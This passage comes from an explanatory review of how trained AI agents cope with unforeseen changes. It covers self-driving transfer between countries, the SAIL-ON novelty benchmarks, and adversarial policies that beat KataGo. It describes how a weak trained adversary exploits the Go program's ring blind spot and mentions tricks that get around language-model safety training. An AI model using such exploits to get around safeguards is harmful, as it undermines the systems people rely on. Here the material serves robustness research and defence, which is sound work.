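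Milton Friedman, another economist, thought the distinction invalid. He wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. His view has some merit, because anyone who acts has to weigh the possible outcomes somehow, and an observer can often work out what odds would justify the choice. Lehman and colleagues reply by asking how a caveman with no concept of a computer could estimate the year the graphics processor would be invented. They also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argued that putting a probability on the invention of the wheel amounts to inventing it.

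An agent can still allow for events that it can't describe. If 3 of the robot's last 100 deliveries involved something new, it can expect roughly 3 surprises in the next 100. That may justify carrying more battery charge than the route requires. Lehman and colleagues give the similar example of an aeroplane that carries spare fuel, which helps it cope with many unexpected situations. But the robot can't use this rate to predict what the surprises will be, or to work out that it should hold up a badge.

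A more technical version of Friedman's view gives the agent a broad prior, a probability distribution over many possible worlds, which it updates as evidence arrives. The objection is that Bayesian methods need a list of possible worlds before they can start. Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP also needed one, and its best policy was only as good as its initial distribution.

In principle, the list could include every world that a computer program can simulate, including worlds with badge readers. But no computer can do the exact calculation, and a practical approximation has to leave out most of the list. Even the full list would help little before the robot saw its first badge reader. It would include worlds where holding up a badge opens the door and worlds where doing so sets off an alarm, and the robot would have little evidence to choose between them. So a broad prior mostly helps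 an agent learn quickly after deployment and doesn't make its policy complete beforehand.

### The closed world of the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has fixed states, actions and transition probabilities. Lehman and colleagues list further assumptions usually made in training: the agent will be used in the same environment it trained in, that environment will not change, each episode is independent of the others, and rewards far in the future count for almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value.

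These assumptions can lead an agent to learn behavior that is harmful over a longer period. A robot might finish each task slightly faster by driving its motors harder. Training doesn't penalize this because the wear is negligible within an episode, but the wear adds up over the robot's life. Training also scores one agent at a time, whereas a company may deploy hundreds of cars with the same policy. If that policy can't handle a rare type of weather, all the cars may fail on the same day.

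Lehman and colleagues add that stronger optimisation can make an agent more fragile, because it rewards shortcuts that work only while the assumptions hold. They compare this with the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models in which large numbers of risky loans would not default together. The CoinRun agents' habit of running right was such a shortcut.

The mathematics is arguably more flexible than this. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment as any function that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the whole history of actions and observations, which includes worlds whose rules change halfway through. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have relaxed the standard assumptions in many ways, but argue that each relaxation still requires someone to describe the possible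 changes numerically. For example, a bounded-parameter MDP allows for imprecise rewards and transition probabilities, but a researcher has to supply the bounds.

The objection seems right about the formalism, which can represent almost anything, but the reply is right about training, because an agent can only practise in environments that a person or program has produced.

### The mushroom

A policy network gives an action for any input, but Lehman and colleagues see "no theoretical reason to assume sensible generalization" far from the training data. Their example is an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat. In training, cap size and thickness were enough to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones, and the network learned a boundary between the two groups. The agent then finds a new species with a cap of medium size and thickness. The network labels it edible or deadly depending on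 which side of the boundary it falls. An agent that allowed for unknown species would leave it alone, even if it looked like a mixture of edible ones.

Ordinary probability can justify the same caution. Suppose a meal is worth 1 and death is worth −1,000. If the mushroom has a 99% chance of being edible, eating it has an expected value of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent should refuse. But the network's estimate may be 99.99%, because nothing it measures distinguishes the new species from the edible ones. The expected value is then about 0.9, and the agent eats. The mistake is a badly overconfident estimate, which the agent could avoid without giving up probabilities.

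Getting a better estimate is hard, though. The classifiers of Kang and colleagues tended to abstain on inputs far from their training data, but this mushroom isn't far away, because both of its measurements are ordinary and the poison is in something the agent doesn't measure. Lehman and colleagues also point out that recognising something new doesn't settle how to respond to it. Leaving a mushroom alone does little harm, but a car that stops on a motorway whenever it sees something new is dangerous.

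A stronger objection is that a change nobody foresaw may still consist of parts the agent knows. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that had trouble with traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer. A policy could cope with this load, even if its designers hadn't foreseen it, if it had learned about traffic lights and trailers, and that goods on a trailer don't direct traffic. The four-legged robot in the previous section coped with mud in much this way.

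This greatly reduces the number of events that should count as truly unknown, but can't eliminate them, because familiar parts sometimes combine in unfamiliar ways. A cleaning robot that has safely used bleach and an acidic descaler separately has no reason from that experience to expect that mixing them releases chlorine gas. Lehman and colleagues point out more generally that small differences in the input can matter a great deal.

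### More data and more tasks

Large language models are the best evidence against the argument. Their training also assumes a closed world, yet people use them for many tasks that no developer listed. Lehman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that with enough data, much of what people do with language amounts to interpolation between examples at a very abstract level. They think something is still missing, and point to references that models invent, new tricks that get around safety training, and the ARC puzzles, which test the ability to pick up unfamiliar skills.

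Lehman and colleagues wrote this in January 2025, noting that language models had until recently done badly at ARC and that the failures of current models are "a moving target". Failures that change with each generation of models are weak evidence of a permanent limit, but the change doesn't show that models will ever stop failing. They also consider whether models could learn to handle the unknown from human writing about it, or by reasoning. They think both may help, but that an agent can reason at length while ignoring the possibility that it has missed something.

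Meta-learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it can adapt to the next one. According to Lehman and colleagues, it still assumes a fixed distribution, but of tasks rather than situations. In the usual setup, the best possible agent first acts to find out which task it has, then carries out a solution it effectively learned in training. It never has to acquire a new kind of skill, so training doesn't reward the ability to do so.

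AdA is the hardest case for this claim. XLand has far too many tasks for an agent to store a solution to each, so AdA had to learn something more general about how to experiment. But its results don't show that experimenting this way would reveal a type of rule that XLand's designers left out. Training on a broader family of tasks extends the range of situations a policy can handle, perhaps greatly, but doesn't make that range unlimited.

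### Anticipating the future or filtering many guesses

Lehman and colleagues call the dominant approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add others they imagine might come up, train a single policy on all of them and deploy it. The alternative is "diversify-and-filter", in which a process keeps producing different solutions and discards those that fail on problems nobody anticipated. They think evolution, science and market competition work largely this way.

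Their leading example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships in the late 1980s. It spread rapidly, displaced native species and clogged water pipes, although its ancestors had evolved elsewhere. They attribute such robustness to four features of evolution:

- Survival over long periods eliminates lineages that can't cope with change.
- Evolution constantly produces new ways of living, each of which is a bet on the future.
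- Each species' adaptations create new problems for the others.
- Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

The comparison favors evolution because the mussels succeeded, and any species that died in the tanks would have gone unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution usually preserves a lineage while a great many individuals die, but a taxi company can't let most of its cars crash to find out which policies are robust.

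Lehman and colleagues suggest filtering policies in simulation. They would train many different policies that all handle ordinary conditions, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. That should help, but people or models still have to anticipate the unusual situations. Ye and colleagues' policy collection-elimination filters stored policies after deployment, but at least one of them has to suit the new environment.

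*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats optimisation and open-ended search for novelty as complementary. Optimisation handles known unknowns, while open-ended search finds solutions and goals that the original problem didn't contain.

### Failure, or only the lack of a guarantee?

Even if the argument is right that there is no theoretical reason to expect sensible behaviour, a policy may still behave sensibly. Ye and colleagues proved that every fixed policy fails in some families of environments, but those families have known probabilities, so in Knight's terms they involve risk rather than uncertainty. No such theorem is available for Knightian uncertainty, because without probabilities there is no average loss to calculate.

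Nobody can certify a policy as complete in an open world, because that would mean checking it against every situation it will meet, including some that nobody has anticipated. The policy may still be good enough for a particular place and period. A robot that meets something wholly new once in 10,000 deliveries, and stops safely when it does, may satisfy its owners for years. How often new situations arise, and how badly the agent handles them, are empirical questions.

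### From American roads to British ones

Lehman and colleagues pointed out that human drivers regularly fly from the United States to Britain and manage to drive a hired car there, though uncomfortably. They thought it "exceedingly ambitious" to transfer a self-driving policy trained only on American data to Britain with no further training.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, trained its system on local data before its cars drove themselves in London. People began driving the cars there in December 2025 (Leggett, 2026), in what Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) describes as a mapping and data-collection phase. About 24 cars took part, and Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that one purpose was to learn about zebra crossings, which often depend on eye contact between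 driver and pedestrian. By April 2026, people had driven tens of thousands of miles, and Waymo had used the data to train its system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). The cars then started to drive themselves on London's streets, with specialists behind the wheel.

The British company Wayve went in the opposite direction, from Britain to the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model at first did worse in the United States, where it had to drive on the other side of the road and handle four-way stops and right turns on red. Its performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks. EV Magazine describes the resulting performance as comparable to the model's performance in Britain, while Autonomous Vehicle International says it was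 approaching that level.

Wayve then tested a model trained on British and American data in Germany. Without any German data, the model performed three times as well as the earlier model had when it was first tested in America. Wayve attributes this to more varied training. Germans also drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already learned the biggest difference from British driving.

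Wayve has since tested a single model much more widely. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the model drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining or high-definition maps. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%) and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. By early 2026, the count had passed 500 cities. Wayve calls these drives zero-shot, but according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, this means the model was not fine-tuned for the particular city, and its training data came from more than 70 countries. In Japan, the model completed drives on its first day, and a month of local data doubled its score on Wayve's own measure (UKTN, 2025).

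These drives had human supervisors, so they show that the model can drive in an unfamiliar city, but not that it is safe there alone. The London robotaxi service that Wayve opened with Uber in September 2026 also started with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). That service doesn't test transfer to a new city, because Wayve had been testing in London since 2018 (Ziady, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*, 2026).

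Lehman's doubts about zero-shot transfer from a single country therefore look reasonable. Wayve's first attempt at it went poorly, and Waymo chose to collect local data first. But the amount of local data was modest, at 500 hours for Wayve and some tens of thousands of miles for Waymo, and a model trained in many countries needed less.

The example also probably does not involve Knightian uncertainty. Anyone can look up which side of the road the British drive on and what a zebra crossing is, and an engineer can collect data on both, as Waymo did. The traffic lights on the trailer are a better example of an unknown unknown, and cars encounter such oddities in their home cities too.

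Over 170 million miles without a human driver in the United States, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. Those miles must have included many situations that nobody planned for. But a good average doesn't rule out serious mistakes in quite familiar situations. Ziady mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic.

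### Agents that never stop learning

A separate argument against relying on a finished policy doesn't depend on unforeseeable events. It starts from the idea that in some problems the best agents never stop learning. Abel and colleagues call such problems continual reinforcement learning and define the idea precisely.

The designer chooses a set of policies, called a basis, for the agent to search through. For example, the basis might be all the policies that a particular neural network can represent by varying its weights. Learning means switching between these policies in response to experience. An agent is a continual learner if it never settles permanently on one policy, and a problem is continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

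Suppose the rewards in the game with actions A and B swap with probability 0.001 before each step. An agent that always picks A earns an average of 0.5 per step in the long run, and so does one that learns for a while and then stops learning. An agent that repeats its last action until it earns nothing, then switches, loses one step per swap and averages 0.999. If the basis consists of "always A" and "always B", the best agent keeps switching between them forever.

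Abel and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with ten grid worlds that had different walls and rewards. The world changed with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. They compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. One version kept learning at a constant rate, while the other reduced its rate to zero over time. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned a higher average reward.

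The definition of continual learning depends on the choice of basis. "Repeat the last action until it fails" is itself a fixed rule with a small memory. If the designer includes it in the basis, the best agent no longer switches between members of the basis, and the same game stops being a continual learning problem. Abel and colleagues prove that a change of basis can almost always have this effect. They argue that the definition is still meaningful because limited memory and computing power restrict which bases a designer can use. It follows that a deployed agent can keep learning without changing its weights, provided that its policy's memory can represent all the adaptation the world will require.

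The big world hypothesis suggests that a policy trained in advance will often be inadequate in an open world. Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that the world is bigger than the agent, according to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). The agent may then lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one to its current experience.

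Suppose the delivery robot serves 10,000 buildings in turn but can store the details of only 100. With fixed knowledge, it would lack the details of the other 9,900, but if it can keep learning, it can discard the details of buildings it has finished serving and store those of the buildings it is working in now. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the skill it needs as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The robot would need this skill even if no building ever changed and its developers had every floor plan.

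How much this matters depends on the job. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* notes that the environment always has more capacity than the agent, because the agent is part of the environment. But a robot that delivers parcels in a single office may have enough capacity for everything relevant to its deliveries, since most of the world doesn't affect them. It would then lose little by not learning. Learning can also do damage, because new training may overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

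### Discovering unknown states and actions

Some researchers have tried to model unknown unknowns mathematically. Their models start with an agent that is unaware of some states or actions and describe how it might find them.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) is about a decision maker who realises that there may be actions she doesn't know about. She can take a special action, "explore", which may reveal a new one. How well she can learn to act depends on the probability of a discovery. If every attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a useful action, she will find it after 100 attempts on average. But if the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt and halves after each failure, the chances add up to 1/2, so there is at least an even chance that she never finds the action, however long she explores.

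An agent can also learn about new possibilities from someone who knows more. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) develops this idea. "Factored" means that the model describes each state by a list of variables, such as whether a door is locked. When an expert's advice mentions a variable or an action missing from the model, the agent adds it. If a receptionist tells the delivery robot that the door needs a badge, the robot could add both the badge and the action of holding it up.

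Advice makes much larger problems manageable. The agent reached optimal behaviour in an environment with about a million states (20 yes-or-no variables), while an earlier robotics application of MDPs with unawareness had about 1,000. The method requires an expert who already knows about what the agent is unaware of, so it can't help with something that is new to everyone.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, consider an agent that stumbles into unknown states on its own. When it reaches one, it gives the new state the average value of all the states it knows, on the grounds that it has no information about it, and then learns as usual. Over T episodes, the total regret is at most of the order of

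√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The average regret per episode therefore falls towards zero.

This may take a long time. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the bound is still about 10% of the largest possible reward after ten billion episodes, ignoring constants. For the original algorithm, which knows all the states from the start, it is about 0.4%. Both figures are upper limits, so an actual agent might do much better.

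The proof also requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. Zhu and colleagues call this a homeland condition. The algorithm relies on optimistic value estimates to explore, so if it valued a new state too low, it might never go back to learn more. The condition ensures that the average is high enough to prevent this, but it would fail if the robot's unexplored corridors included an excellent shortcut. The set of actions is also fixed, so the agent could discover a badge reader but not the action of holding up a badge.

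The algorithm also would not be cautious with the mushroom. In an unknown state, it takes the action with the highest average estimated value across known states, so it eats the mushroom if eating has usually been better than walking past. The agent can learn from this mistake only because the model returns it to the same starting state for the next episode.

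## What happens to trained game-playing agents when the rules or opponents change?

Games make it easy to measure how badly an agent copes with unforeseen changes, because a researcher can change one rule, keep the rest fixed and count the wins. From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme of such tests called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In its announcement, DARPA (2019) contrasted Go and chess, whose rigid rules it said AI had mastered, with the surprise enemy moves, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain that troops face. AI's mastery of Go later turned out to be less complete than the announcement suggested.

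### How SAIL-ON tested agents

In earlier research, the people who designed an agent often also designed the changes used to test it, so the changes weren't really unforeseen. According to Holder and colleagues, SAIL-ON separated the ten teams that built agents from the six that tested them. The testers invented the novelties and kept them secret. The test domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Other domains involved recognising images or human activities. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military one.

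| Type of novelty | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act for themselves | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
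| Environment | Something that doesn't depend on any particular piece | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other players are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | A series of changes that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Not all of these call for a response. A chess program that ignores the clock will play just as well against a slower opponent.

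In each trial, an agent plays a series of games that are normal at first. At some point the testers introduce a novelty without announcing it, and it stays for the rest of the trial. A baseline agent that plays the normal game well but cannot adapt plays the same series. The testers repeat the trial many times and vary when the novelty arrives.

Two formulas then summarise how well the agent reacted. Novelty reaction performance compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it:

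NRP = agent after / baseline before

Performance task improvement compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline's win rate is 0.9 before the change and 0.2 after it, and the adaptive agent's win rate is 0.6 after it. Then NRP is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, so the agent has kept or regained two thirds of the baseline's original win rate. PTI is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, where 0.5 would mean the agent only matched the baseline after the change.

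Either number can be misleading by itself. If the baseline's win rate falls to 0.01 and the agent's to 0.04, PTI is a high 0.8, but NRP is only 0.04. If both win rates stay at 0.9 after the change, PTI is only 0.5, even though neither agent got worse. The testers also calculated both measures for the first 10% of games after the change, and PTI for the last 10%, to separate an agent's immediate reaction from its eventual recovery.

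### Monopoly, Doom and Minecraft

A small difference in how the game changes can decide whether an agent needs to adapt. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the programme's Monopoly simulator and give an example. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, share a colour, and a player has to own both before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each property becomes its own set, and whoever owns one can build on it at once. If both turn lime green, they still form one set, and an agent can carry on as before.

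Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, tested a Monopoly agent trained by reinforcement learning, which normally won 69% of games against three rule-based opponents. When players lost $500 for passing GO instead of collecting money, the agent won about 5% more games. When they gained $1,000, it won about 20% fewer. The agent did worst when owners could collect rent only while they were in jail. Its wins fell by 99.9%, from about 6,900 games in 10,000 to fewer than 10.

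The same researchers took an agent trained on the normal version of ViZDoom and changed one rule at a time, with 1,000 games for each rule:

| Rule change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Changing position costs 1 health point | 31.5% |
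| Rotating costs 2 health points | 0.4% |
| After rotating, the player turns a further 15 degrees to the left | 0.0% |

The last result is the clearest failure of correctness. The agent normally turns 45 degrees, so under the new rule a left turn becomes 60 degrees and a right turn 30. A player who noticed the change could adjust for it. When a rule change reduces health or ammunition, some of the drop in win rate may be unavoidable because the game is harder for any player. Bercasio and colleagues were looking for changes that would shift the win rate a lot, so their figures show how far a trained policy's win rate can fall, not how often a rule change will lower it.

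The adaptive agents in SAIL-ON did better, though unevenly. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report an independent evaluation in which their Monopoly agent came first on most measures. It had no pre-trained policy network. It looked one move ahead and valued the result with a formula whose entries, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, it updated when it saw them change. Without any novelty, it won 76.5% of games against three baseline agents. With novelties, it won:

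| What the testers changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added new classes of objects or actions | 71.1% | 64.9% | 28.9% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 70.5% | 94.4% | 61.5% |
| Moved properties or regrouped their colours | 75.0% | 78.1% | 81.6% |

Some changes made the game easier for this agent, but the hard new classes cut its wins by more than half. The nearest competitor won 43.2% of those games. The testers kept the details secret, but a likely reason is that the formula could account for a new rent but had no term for a new kind of thing. Successor features had the same problem with the wet floor.

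In the Minecraft domain, the agent has to gather wood and rubber and make a pogo stick, which takes a plan of about 60 actions. *NovelCraft* (2022) describes a novelty in which some trees stop yielding rubber, so the agent has to change several steps of the plan. *NovelGym* (2024) reports how long recovery takes in a similar crafting game. After a change involving an axe, an agent that kept training with PPO needed about 114,000 steps to adapt and then succeeded 97% of the time. An agent that combined planning with learning needed about 68,000 steps and then always succeeded. An agent can easily take that many steps in a simulator, but Langley's problem statement allows only limited experience after the change.

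### People and agents in a changed physical world

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared agents with people on a benchmark that uses Angry Birds, where the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They applied one novelty of each of the eight types to five kinds of task, such as rolling a ball into a pig or making something fall on it. They designed all 40 combinations so that the usual solution would no longer work.

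The three learning agents, all using DQN, trained on the normal version of a task and then faced 40 changed tasks in each trial. One kept its policy fixed, one continued training in the usual way, and one had an added component for adapting to novelty. The 47 people, none of them experienced players, faced only four changed tasks. The table gives the percentage solved of the last two tasks for people and the last 20 for agents.

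| Novelty | People | Fixed | Still training | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 |
| Agents: a fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 |
| Actions: a familiar updraught gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 |
| Interactions: wooden balls become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 |
| Relations: the slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment: gravity points upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
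| Goals: the updraught pushes down instead | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 |
| Events: a storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 |

Across the eight novelties, people solved an average of 84% of the tasks, the fixed policy 15%, the agent that kept training 19% and the adaptive agent 44%. Ordinary further training therefore recovered very little of the lost performance within 40 tasks.

The zeros occurred because these agents aimed with a trajectory planner, supplied by the researchers, that assumed the usual slingshot position and gravity. When either changed, the planner miscalculated every shot, and the agents couldn't correct this by choosing a different target. An agent that fired at random solved 3% of the tasks with inverted gravity, more than any of the others.

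People correctly noticed the novelty in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed task, whereas the researchers told the learning agents when the change happened. The adaptive agent overtook people on the magnetic balls, but it had ten times as many tasks to learn from. People, however, have handled falling and rolling objects all their lives, while each agent had trained on one narrow set of game levels. Some of the gap therefore reflects the agents' experience and not only how they learned.

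### What the programme learned

Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't need to adapt if its method doesn't depend on what changed. *NovelGym* includes such a case, in which a change involving a chest counted as a novelty for some agents but not for the one that combined planning with learning.

SAIL-ON also required agents to detect novelties and, in its final phase, to describe them. How well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Gopalakrishnan's Monopoly agent correctly detected the hard changes to the board's layout in only 32% of trials, yet it won 81.6% of those games. Describing the novelty did not significantly improve adaptation either.

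In *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a talk on lessons from the programme, Scheirer agrees that detecting a novelty is of little use by itself. But he thinks an agent must characterise the novelty to separate changes that matter from those it can ignore. The two views are compatible if the agents' descriptions were too coarse. For example, knowing that a change is of the type "relations" doesn't tell a player how to aim from the other side of the screen.

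Holder and colleagues found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a task will be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of possible changes which ones a policy will handle. Interactive domains have one advantage over perceptual ones, because a game-playing agent can try things out and get feedback whenever it acts, while an image classifier needs someone to supply the right labels.

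The firewall made the results harder for outside reviewers to check, but Holder and colleagues consider it essential. Scheirer warns that any leak from the testers to the designers shrinks the space of possible novelties. He recommends making that space so large that nobody could write responses to most of it by hand.

### Fixed strategies when the payoffs change

The programme also funded a study of agents that never adapt. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 changes to the payoffs, and ten poker strategies under five changes to the rules. Every strategy played every other before and after each change. The strategies were hand-written, so the results concern fixed policies in general, not trained ones in particular.

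In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the study's normal version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers scored each match so that the two players' results add up to 1, which makes it zero-sum.

The average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% confidence level, and one more did at the 95% level. Because the contest is zero-sum, these 28 include strategies that did better as well as strategies that did worse.

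The effect depended heavily on how the payoffs changed. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect. When both players always got the same payoff, every strategy scored 0.5. When a lone cooperator got 15,200 and a lone defector got 1,110, strategies that tended to cooperate moved ahead.

The average scores of strategies that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, while tit-for-tat's stayed nearly constant. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over a match, it can therefore be the only player cooperating at most one more time than it is the only player defecting, so under most payoffs neither player gets far ahead.

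That makes tit-for-tat robust, but not correct. In the version that rewards lone cooperators, it earns 15,200 in the first round against an opponent that always defects, then defects too and earns 1 in every later round. A player who kept cooperating would earn 15,200 every round.

The poker changes had less effect. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown changed the average share of the money by about 0.09, and allowing only all-in bets or folds after the first shared cards changed it by about 0.07. Even shuffling the order in which hands beat each other had a smaller effect. The strategy that chose its actions at random had the best average under the new rules. But under the normal rules it had already taken 76% of the money from one of the two most elaborate strategies, so its opponents weren't strong to begin with. Kejriwal and colleagues also point out that real changes may be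 gradual, unlike a new rule that takes effect all at once.

### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely enclosing it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes it play better.

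In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept the rules of Go the same and trained a new opponent, or adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

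The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

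Another adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays much better than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

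This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help. The expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the method against other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

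The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, so a good policy would beat it nearly every time. If a win counts as 1, KataGo's regret against it is close to 0.97 at 4,096 visits. Expert average performance therefore does not establish that a policy is correct, even when the rules stay the same. The opponent is part of the environment, and KataGo had practised against opponents that played like itself. As with the coin's position in CoinRun, training had hardly varied a feature that mattered.

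KataGo's weakness seldom matters in ordinary play. Go players had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. They had to search for it deliberately, but people can now learn to exploit it at will.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. A later version won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

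Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained for longer, along with two others. None of the three held up against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | New adversary | Adversary's wins | KataGo's or the new program's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
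| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of network | Adapted ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

Practice from ring positions had again reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but training the adversary further raised it to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back.

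For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. Given a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo won over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The next adversary then used a slightly different ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one did not transfer smoothly to the next.

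The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might have learned a local way of checking whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to rings. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents of its own strength may never explore such positions.

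The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In that experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can practise against many more of them before anyone uses it. They also suggest letting the program keep updating as its opponents search for weaknesses, instead of relying on a fixed policy.

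## How well do pre-trained robot policies work in homes and scenes they have not seen?

The agents in Angry Birds and Doom had each trained on one game before the rules changed. Developers of household robots now train a single policy on much broader data: images and text from the web, videos of people doing chores, and recordings of many kinds of robot. They hope it will work in kitchens that were not in its training data. Such policies have done so in several tests since 2025, but in others, moving a camera made almost every attempt fail.

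### How a vision-language-action model learns

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models like π₀.₅. Training usually starts with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to answer questions about images. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains the robot's camera images, its joint positions, the commands that moved it, and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". The network learns to predict the next commands from the images, joint positions, and instruction.

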